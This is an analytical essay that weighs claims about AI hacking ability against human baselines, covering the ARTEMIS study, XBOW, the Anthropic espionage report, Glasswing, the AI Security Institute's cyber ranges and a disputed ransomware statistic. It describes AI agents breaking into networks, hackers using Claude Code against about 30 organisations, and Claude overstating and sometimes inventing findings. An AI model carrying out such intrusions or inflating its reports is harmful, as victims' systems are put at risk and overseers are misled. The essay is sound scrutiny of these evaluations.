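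The $60 hourly rate is a weak baseline, and a better one might have supported the claim. The researchers derived it from a job site's average salary of $125,034 a year, which leaves out an employer's overheads and profit. They paid their participants $2,000 for ten hours' work, or $200 an hour. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN*, a sales page for a rival automated tester, puts the price of a human test of a web application in the low-to-mid five figures. Penetrify benefits from making human testers look expensive, but even at half that price, a hired firm would cost much more than A2.

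The agents' reported cost was also incomplete. The $59 covers only model fees. It leaves out the researcher who watched each agent at all times, ready to stop it, and the university's IT staff, who monitored the network and checked the reports.

### How far the order depends on the formula

A2 ranked third by valid findings, second by severity and third by complexity, which is good evidence that it performed like one of the stronger professionals. The claim that it beat nine of the ten is less secure, because it beat only eight when ranked by valid findings alone or complexity alone.

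The formula matters more for the human testers. Person 4 found as many valid weaknesses as the winner and had the highest severity score, but came ninth on complexity and fourth overall. Many of Person 4's findings were outdated programs with publicly known flaws. The complexity score suggests that Person 4 mostly confirmed these flaws without exploiting them, which the formula penalises. A client who wanted the most dangerous weaknesses fixed first would probably have preferred Person 4's report to all the others.

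The instructions may have widened that gap. Jones wrote that all the agents received the same instructions as the people, but the paper prints two different texts. The agents' prompt opens with an instruction to find, exploit and log everything they can. The people were told to provide whatever would give a client the best value, and to document destructive actions without carrying them out. A tester who followed those instructions had less reason to spend time exploiting a flaw that clearly existed.

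Person 4's severity score also appears to be wrong. The paper's appendix rates every finding, and those ratings reproduce the severity scores of the other nine people and both ARTEMIS configurations. Person 4's ratings add up to 72, but the results table gives 64, a difference equal to one critical weakness. With 72, Person 4 would have 93.8 points overall, 1.4 behind A2.

A2's lead over Person 2 was only 5.2 points, so a single judgement could have reversed it. Four contestants reported what looks like the same weakness in a staff and student directory. The graders rated it critical for A2 and two of the people, but low for Person 1. The difference may have been justified, since A2's report seems to have shown that the directory exposed more. If they had rated it low for A2 too, A2's score would have dropped to 89.2, putting it third.

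The research team, which had built one of the contestants, checked findings with the university's IT staff. The paper describes no blind grading, so the team probably knew whose work it was rating. Still, the grades don't look lenient, since the graders rejected two of A2's eleven submissions, lowered three of the severity ratings it had assigned and raised one.

Person 1, the only human who beat A2, had explored the network's public side before the official start, and A2 might have come first without that head start. The design may also have favored A2. The researchers studied Person 2's session and used it to design a second version of the ARTEMIS framework, but they don't say which runs used that version. If A2 used it, its developers had already watched a strong professional work on the same network, so the network was not a held-out test.

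Each configuration of ARTEMIS ran once, against ten people. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for meaningful significance tests.

### What the agents missed

The agents raised false alarms far more often than the people did. Graders rejected five of A1's eleven submissions, one of them as a duplicate, but only two of the 71 from the ten people. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

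ARTEMIS also did poorly on tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten human testers found a serious weakness reachable through an ordinary web page. ARTEMIS found lesser problems on the same device, reported them and moved on. Its reliance on text commands helped it once, on an older server whose page modern browsers refuse to load. The human testers gave up, while both configurations of ARTEMIS found a critical flaw.

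The researchers later gave A1 hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill but often failed to recognise where to look. This is reasonable, although a strong enough hint comes close to giving away the answer.

The human testers also missed many weaknesses. Together the ten found 49, but none found more than 13, and most of the 49 were each found by only one or two testers. A client who hired one of them for ten hours would have learned of at most about a quarter of the known weaknesses. Adding a second tester, human or AI, would probably have revealed more than replacing the first with a better one.

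### Who ran the study, and what they disclosed

Four of the paper's thirteen authors list both Gray Swan AI and a university as affiliations: Eliot Jones, one of the three project leads, at Stanford, and Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. The paper acknowledges a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI. It has no separate statement of competing interests. Another project lead, Jasper, mentions work at OpenAI in *ARTEMIS*, a page on Jasper's personal website, but the paper lists Jasper only at Stanford.

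OpenAI's funding doesn't seem to have skewed the results in its favor. Its agent, Codex, finished eleventh, and the configuration built entirely on GPT-5 did much worse than the one that mixed models.

Gray Swan's interest is easier to see. It doesn't sell ARTEMIS, whose code is free, but it sells tests and safeguards for AI agents. Jones argues in the announcement that existing evaluations understate what agents can do and that the models' built-in refusals are easy to get past, then describes Gray Swan's products and invites readers to book a demonstration. The study does support the first argument. On a standard set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 inside ARTEMIS and 19.4 inside CyAgent, a gap the puzzles didn't reveal.

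Jones also calls the network "hardened". All ten people found at least one critical weakness in it within about ten hours.

### The view from companies that sell human testers

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies invite outside hackers to report flaws, and it also sells AI testing. Two of its executives, Aggarwal and Singh, argue in *Stanford's Test Proves the Point* that the Stanford study supports a "hybrid" of AI agents and human experts, which is what HackerOne offers. They correctly report that the best person scored 17% more than the best agent, and over 60% more on complexity.

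Those figures use different human baselines. Gray Swan counted how many people A2 beat, and HackerOne measured how far A2 fell short of the one person who beat it. That person had a head start, which Aggarwal and Singh don't mention. A client who hires a tester also can't count on getting the best of ten.

HackerOne also makes the AI look more thorough than the study does. It writes that the agents continued systematically until they had fully explored each path. Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on, so it sometimes missed a more serious flaw on the same machine. HackerOne sells both AI agents and human testing, so it benefits from presenting the agents as thorough and the people as creative.

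Other firms drew similar conclusions. Security Boulevard quotes an executive at Bugcrowd, which also organises human hackers, predicting that agents will "struggle with creativity". Diana Kelley of Noma Security expects AI to assist experts rather than replace them. Both may be right, but both companies would find it hard to say otherwise.

Surveys raise the same problem. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey by Cobalt, a penetration-testing company. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026), apparently covering the same survey, adds that more than three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanners had missed critical flaws. These results show what customers think of the tools but don't compare them with human testers, and every professional in the Stanford study missed critical flaws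 too.

### XBOW's 28 minutes against 40 hours

XBOW, a startup that sells automated penetration tests, had already made the bolder claim in August 2024 that its system matched a top human tester. It had directed several testing firms to write 104 new web security exercises, each with a hidden token, or "flag", that proves success. XBOW hired five testers to attempt them: one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior. The principal, who had more than twenty years' experience, solved 85% of the exercises in 40 hours. The others each solved 59% or less. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes.

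XBOW's score is more convincing than many in this field. The company commissioned new exercises, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers, and scoring by captured flags left little room for generous grading. XBOW also compared its system with the strongest of its five human testers, although a comparison with their average would have made the system look much better.

The comparison of times is weaker. XBOW gave the testers 40 hours to solve as many exercises as they could, and didn't set out to measure how quickly a person could reach 85%. The software's 28 minutes works out at 16 seconds an exercise, so it almost certainly worked on many at once. Its elapsed time then depends partly on how many copies a company is willing to run. The ratio of 86 to 1 therefore doesn't measure skill, though a customer may well value the speed.

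XBOW (2026) has since made a larger claim, writing in March that its system had matched a principal tester's "40-hour manual assessment" in 28 minutes. An assessment normally means examining a client's system without knowing what is wrong with it, but the 2024 test consisted of separate exercises, each with a known solution.

The exercises have also lost most of their value as a test. XBOW made all 104 public in September 2024, so outsiders could try them, but developers could also tune their products to them. Penetrify writes that XBOW now considers the set largely solved across the industry.

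### First place on HackerOne

In June 2025 XBOW took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, which ranks hackers by the reputation they earn for reporting flaws to companies that run programmes on the site. Serious flaws earn more reputation. The Donut (2025) reported that XBOW made about 1,060 submissions in 90 days, with 54 classed as critical and 242 as high.

The leaderboard was a tougher test than the exercises in one respect, because the companies that received XBOW's reports judged them, and XBOW didn't choose the graders. But the leaderboard has no common task or time limit, and it rewards volume. Many human hackers take part in their spare time, while XBOW's software could search many companies' systems day and night. First place therefore shows that XBOW could find many real flaws across many targets, but not that it would beat a good tester on any one of them.

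About 45% of the flaws were still unresolved when XBOW announced the result. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits the system with 285 vulnerabilities, just over a quarter of the submissions. NYU doesn't explain what happened to the rest, but duplicates, rejected reports and reports that companies hadn't yet judged probably account for much of the difference.

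XBOW described its system as fully autonomous, a common claim that Futurism remarked often turns out to be more complicated. XBOW disclosed that its own staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. The software still did the searching, but the staff's review may have kept out some false alarms of the kind that hurt ARTEMIS. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, also credits checks that don't use language models. He told an audience he had given them good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

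The ranking brought XBOW publicity at a useful time. Slashdot's *XBOW's AI-Powered Pentester Grabs Top Rank on HackerOne* reported it alongside the $75 million in funding that XBOW announced the same day. In August XBOW (2025) reported that it had reached first place globally for the second quarter and said that this had "decisively answered" its question about AI's abilities. It then ended its effort on the leaderboard to concentrate on customers. In a later product launch, XBOW dated its global first place to June, when it had claimed only first place in the US, and said it had outperformed "thousands of human hackers".

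### Tests with newer models

The ARTEMIS study used models from 2025, and nobody appears to have rerun it with newer ones. The closest thing to a retest comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that sells neither AI nor human penetration testing. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistants brought no statistically significant improvement in people's performance on a set of hacking challenges, and people almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, later solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance.

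The result suggests that a human baseline from 2025 can become outdated quickly, even when the people had AI to help them. It is weaker evidence about professionals, because RAND studied what AI does for people without special expertise, and the challenges were puzzles rather than a live network.

Comparisons with experts were closer. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a benchmark by Hack The Box, a company that trains security teams. Teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them. The second finding suits Hack The Box because its customers want to become better hackers. As with XBOW's exercises, the winner depends on whether the headline figure is speed or the number solved.

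Companies that build products on these models have a mixed interest in how good the models are. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), XBOW found Anthropic's Claude Mythos extremely powerful at auditing source code but less good at confirming that a flaw was exploitable. XBOW's own software adds that confirmation step. Axios also reported that vendors agreed the models did best alongside experienced researchers.

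Other agents share some of the weaknesses that Lin and colleagues saw in ARTEMIS. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of what they have learned between one stage of an attack and the next. A review that large inevitably rests on older models, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on the same day as Markovic's article that two new OpenAI models had beaten the British government's most difficult simulated network.

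## Cyber claims by AI laboratories and the outside tests of them

AI laboratories also publish claims about what their models can do in computer security. Outsiders can check some of these directly, because they concern public software or published mathematics. Other claims rest on records that only the company can see. The best known is Anthropic's estimate of how much of a spying campaign AI carried out.

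### AI's share of an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a group of hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The report's headline figure was that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

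Anthropic's full report credited AI with 80 to 90% of "all tactical work", with people in supervisory roles. But its shorter blog post, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, credited AI with "80-90% of the campaign". That is a broader claim, because a campaign includes choosing the targets and deciding when to go ahead, and people did both.

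Anthropic inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It didn't define a unit of tactical work, and the share depends heavily on the unit chosen. The report gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Measured in time, AI did roughly 95% of the work in both, more than Anthropic claimed. People's share is much larger if the work is measured in decisions, since they approved the break-in and chose which data to steal.

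Anthropic also says it could see only what the hackers did with Claude. The hackers had written the software that directed Claude, and they had to check its results because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Anthropic saw signs that they later handed their access to other teams. Most of this work would have happened outside Claude, so Anthropic could only guess how much there was. Counting all of it would lower AI's share of the total.

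The report describes the request rates as "physically impossible" for people. Thousands of requests at several a second do show that software was sending them, but ordinary scanning tools work at that speed too, and Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic also wrote that AI agents can now do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", but it had no human baseline, since no such team had attempted the same targets. The ARTEMIS study at least tested people and agents on the same network.

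Outsiders could not recompute the figure because Anthropic published no logs, no victims' names and none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. It notified the victims and the authorities, who may know more. Anthropic did not say why it left these details out of its public account. It may have wanted to spare the victims publicity and to avoid helping imitators by releasing the hackers' instructions to Claude, but it could have done both and still explained how it counted.

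Security specialists were sceptical. Dan Tentler, the co-founder of a security company, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic later conceded part of the critics' case in an analysis of misuse. It gave the campaign its maximum risk score, but wrote that the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers, and that the campaign stood out because an AI agent ran it. That claim is more careful than the percentage, and probably true. The percentage is best read as "most of the hands-on work", since the report doesn't support a more exact number.

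### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave companies and open-source projects access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

At the launch, Anthropic compared the model with skilled people only indirectly. It wrote that finding such flaws had required expertise held by a few specialists, and that some of the model's discoveries had "survived decades of human review". That survival is close to worthless as a human baseline, because any new flaw in old software has survived every earlier review, whether a person or a model finds it. Nobody recorded how long the earlier reviewers spent on the code, or whether they were looking for security problems.

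Anthropic also reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, had asked the model in the evening for a working attack and found one finished the next morning. This is better evidence because it concerns what non-experts can now do. But readers can't tell from a story about successes how many other requests failed.

The headline figure was "thousands" of serious flaws. At the time, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that 99% of them remained to be fixed and that Anthropic hadn't reported how many had been validated by people. VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, made the first outside count a week after the launch. It searched the public catalogue of known flaws, where each entry is called a CVE, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. A low count after a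 week proves little, because software projects need time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it.

By June the security expert Bruce Schneier was less patient. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, and it partly answered Schneier's objection. Its public ledger lists a *hash* for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing the text changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company wrote them down earlier. This prevents it from inventing discoveries afterwards, though it doesn't show that a finding is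 serious. Anthropic offered no similar check for the espionage report.

### Confirmed, reported, fixed and exploited

The table shows the running totals that Anthropic (2026) publishes on a dashboard, as of 2 November. The last row comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a report by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source project, often as volunteers.

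| Measure | Count | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | Six security firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Fixed | 629 on the dashboard, 217 in the ledger | Maintainers |
| Exploited | 2 of 442 catalogue entries | Attackers |

These numbers don't count successive stages of one process. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight from Anthropic to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Meanwhile, thousands of confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer. A large number of reports therefore doesn't imply a large number of confirmed flaws, or the reverse.

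People had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but this rate is weak evidence about the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic gives priority to findings it considers serious, so the reviewed ones are probably not a random sample. Anthropic also defines a true positive generously. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) counts any real bug, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

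Maintainers apply a tougher standard. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public, VulnCheck found that curl had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Curl had therefore rejected about three-quarters of those it had assessed. Its code has had unusually close scrutiny, and a project with more neglected code would probably accept more. But severity ratings also seem to fall when maintainers review them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

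Garrity's count of fixes got the most attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Some of the article's percentages are wrong or misleading. Its "almost 13%" is the share of all 37,966 candidates that had been reported to maintainers, but those 4,866 flaws are 92% of the ledger's 5,276 valid entries.

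The ledger's count of 217 also understates the repairs. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the two sources in September, when the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Over the next two months the ledger gained 15 fixes, which VulnCheck presented as evidence that repairs had stalled, but the dashboard gained 208. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. Between then and November, the patched share of reports doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reports tripled.

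Twelve per cent is still low, but it reflects maintainers' time and willingness as much as the quality of the findings. Each report in the backlog takes somebody hours to assess, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people can check or repair them.

The number of flaws exploited is the worst of these measures for judging the programme, because Glasswing exists to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. VulnCheck argues that two exploited flaws out of 442 undermine the warnings about danger, but a successful programme would also produce a low number. The 442 entries are about 0.5% of the year's catalogue, which does suggest that Anthropic's launch exaggerated its share of the problem.

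None of these counts includes what Glasswing's corporate partners fix in their own products. Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits repairs by companies such as Microsoft or Cisco. One partner's total is public. Anthropic's sales page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* credits Mythos Preview with 271 additional fixes in Mozilla's April Firefox release, more than 20 times the monthly average. Mozilla decides what goes into Firefox, so this is stronger evidence than anything Anthropic could count by itself.

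Both critics also have something to sell. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck's article ends with an advertisement for its products, then describes KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search for flaws that Cornelißen's own site runs. KIberschutz reports that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's claim about HAWK was much easier to settle. HAWK was a digital signature method, used to prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years without breaking it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so losing half the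 bits makes an attack vastly easier.

PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had strong reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's work and the expertise to find one, so their concession is better evidence for that work than praise from a neutral reviewer would be.

Two years of expert review is also a better human baseline than decades of people reading old code, because these experts were trying to break the scheme. The baseline is still loose, because nobody knows how many hours they spent, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. A researcher also worked with the model, so the result compares people using AI with people working without this model. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk.

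### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests new models, often before release. It neither sells AI nor competes with it, but it depends on the laboratories for early access. Its main tests of hacking ability are *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must take over without human help.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The conditions were easy, since the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute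 concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range. This is only an estimate, so it shouldn't carry much weight in a comparison of costs. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) used it to compare costs and concluded that a human expert would be cheaper. Bowley put the AI's cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success, since most attempts failed, and the expert's at $1,750 to $2,625, but gave the expert 14 hours. At 20 hours and the same hourly rates, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the AI. Bowley also assumed that the expert would succeed every time, which nobody had tested.

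The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* discloses how the institute gets its human times. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. It uses these times to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long an expert needs, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In February the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. The institute also capped how much text each model could process, which made the models look less capable than they were.

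A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the first version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in three of ten. The newer version also finished a second range, which the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. Schneier had denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws in software. Simulated networks test a different skill, but these results suggest that Mythos Preview's lead was real in April and had narrowed a great deal within weeks. With ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could be chance.

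The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range, which came in December. Its network was better protected, and the institute had deliberately left no route for the models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that the institute spent five months on the range, built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

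| Model (all from OpenAI) | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises coverage that went further by comparing the model's five hours with five months of human work. The five months are how long the network took to build, which doesn't show how long a person would need to break into it.

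Several conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no passwords, but in effect they began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. Thesis9 adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

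These limits matter to a company wondering whether the public version of the model could break into its network now. They matter much less to the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, though the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The institute plans to test attackers with and without a foothold separately. It regards the results as a minimum, since a model that passes a test might also pass a harder one.

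### Results that sell and results that alarm

In security, the same result can advertise a model and justify restricting it to approved customers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to find flaws, then cited that ability on its sales page. It ended the espionage report by arguing that the abilities the hackers had misused also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's separate arrangement with three tiers of access. Alarming results also strengthen the case for regulation, and an established laboratory can often afford compliance more easily than a new competitor.

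Outsiders also can't test a laboratory's claims about a model they can't use, which is why the institute's early access is so valuable.

A claim that suits a company's commercial interests can still be true. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the highest rating on its own cyber risk scale, "Critical", and the institute says its results support that rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader help with security work, and limited a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved users. A company that only wanted sales would have had good reason to avoid these restrictions by giving the model a lower rating.

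## Three widely repeated statistics on ransomware, work hours and failed AI projects

Three of the most repeated statistics of 2025 were that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, that existing technology could automate 57% of US work hours, and that 95% of companies get no return from generative AI. None of them came from giving people and AI the same work, and neither did Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of a spying campaign. Researchers decided what would count as an AI attack, an automatable hour or a return, and the percentages depend heavily on those decisions.

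### How a working paper arrived at 80%

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (April 2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 (2,272 of 2,811, or 80.83%). Two of the four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI software for managing cyber risk, and one of them was its co-founder.

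The researchers labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted all of their attacks, without looking for signs of AI in each one. The table shows the number of attacks they gave for each group and the source they cited beside its name. CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publishes advisories on how particular groups operate.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited beside the group's name |
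|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 189 | CISA advisory |
| Black Basta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on stopping Cactus |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on a group "powered by AI" |

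Even a well-supported label for a group is weak evidence about its individual attacks. Most of these groups rent their software to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the break-ins. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023) says LockBit's methods vary significantly because its affiliates are numerous and unconnected. If one affiliate used a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, that would not show how the others broke in, but Siegel and colleagues' method would still count all 815 attacks as AI-driven.

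The total of 2,811 equals the number of attacks in 2024 by ten groups that the paper lists in a later table, so the 80% is a share of those groups' attacks, not of all ransomware attacks. The total leaves out every other gang, including Clop, which the paper presents as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware. The 539 attacks that the researchers treated as not involving AI all came from two of the ten groups, Play with 340 and Medusa with 199. Yet the table's title describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

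The same table shows that the eight groups carried out 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks in 2023, or 82%. By this measure, AI's share of ransomware fell slightly in 2024, although the researchers described AI's role as growing. The method can't detect whether criminals are adopting AI, because it only measures how active certain gangs were.

Smaller errors suggest that nobody checked the numbers closely. The paper describes 2,811 as the total for 2023 and 2024, but the table shows that it covers only 2024. The counts for ALPHV and Black Basta are swapped between two tables, which doesn't affect the total. The paper also lists 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023, although CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) dates the group to February 2024. CISA adds that RansomHub was formerly known as Cyclops and Knight, so the count may include attacks under those names.

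### What the cited advisories contain

Four of the eight groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, have only a CISA advisory beside their names. The LockBit advisory mentions AI once, in a list of advice for defenders, where it warns that criminals may use systems such as ChatGPT to make fraudulent emails harder to recognise. It does not say that LockBit did so. It describes affiliates using ordinary scripts, free software and commercial security-testing tools.

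CISA's accounts of how the other three groups work don't mention AI. RansomHub's affiliates guessed passwords, sent fraudulent emails and took attack code from public websites. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) advisory on ALPHV describes criminals who pretend to be a company's IT staff by phone or text message. In its *#StopRansomware* (2024) advisory on Black Basta, criminals flood an employee's inbox with spam, then call as technical support, offer to fix the problem and ask the employee to install software that gives the attackers remote access.

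The next table shows what happens to the headline figure as the weakest labels come off.

| Groups counted as AI users | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten "AI associated" groups | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight groups behind the headline figure | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| Without the four that have only a CISA advisory | 565 | 20.1% |
| Also without Akira, whose source is a prediction | 251 | 8.9% |
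| FunkSec alone | 74 | 2.6% |

Only FunkSec has a cited source whose title describes the group as using AI, and that title includes the word "alleged". These percentages show how much of the 80% depends on each kind of evidence, and don't estimate the true share of attacks involving AI. About three-quarters of the 80% depends on documents that don't support the label.

The researchers did cite other sources elsewhere. In a longer list of about 30 groups, they cite a Microsoft post about hackers working for governments and an online collection of reports on criminals' use of AI. They also cite security companies' descriptions of LockBit's software. But they often credit AI with things that ordinary programs have done for years. They call it AI when LockBit 3.0 starts encrypting files at night or at weekends, and when Maze rewrites its code to avoid detection. They also describe WannaCry and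 NotPetya as AI-powered, although both programs spread around the world in 2017 through known flaws, without any AI.

CISA's history of LockBit also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the group's success. LockBit was already the most widely deployed ransomware in 2022. Version 3.0, which the paper presents as a prime example of autonomous decision-making, appeared in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

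### How the figure spread

The paper attracted most of its attention in September 2025, after MIT Sloan promoted it in an article on its own website. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told security professionals that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data" and that criminals no longer relied on manual work. The attacks were real, but nobody had collected data on AI use in them. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* went further and presented the remaining 20%, which consisted only of Play and Medusa, as a separate finding.

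The claim also circulated inside MIT. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *MIT CAMS AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary* records Stuart Madnick, a professor in the group, telling the audience that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. A co-founder of Safe Security spoke on a panel at the same event. Hearing the number from an MIT professor made it sound much more reliable than hearing it from a company selling protection against AI attacks.

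Each retelling made the claim stronger. In the body of the paper, the researchers attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". That is a claim about gangs, and it is the only version that resembles what the researchers counted. In their summary and subtitle, they presented AI as the driver of the attacks. Sivesind then wrote that AI had powered the attacks and described systems that could run a whole campaign by themselves.

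### The criticism and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware gangs, read the paper that autumn and called it "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports his main complaint, that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI. Beaumont also pointed out that it treated Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, who became known for stopping WannaCry in 2017, wrote that the definition amounted to gangs using AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the researchers never explained how they knew even this. Hutchins had tracked many of the gangs professionally and said they did not use AI.

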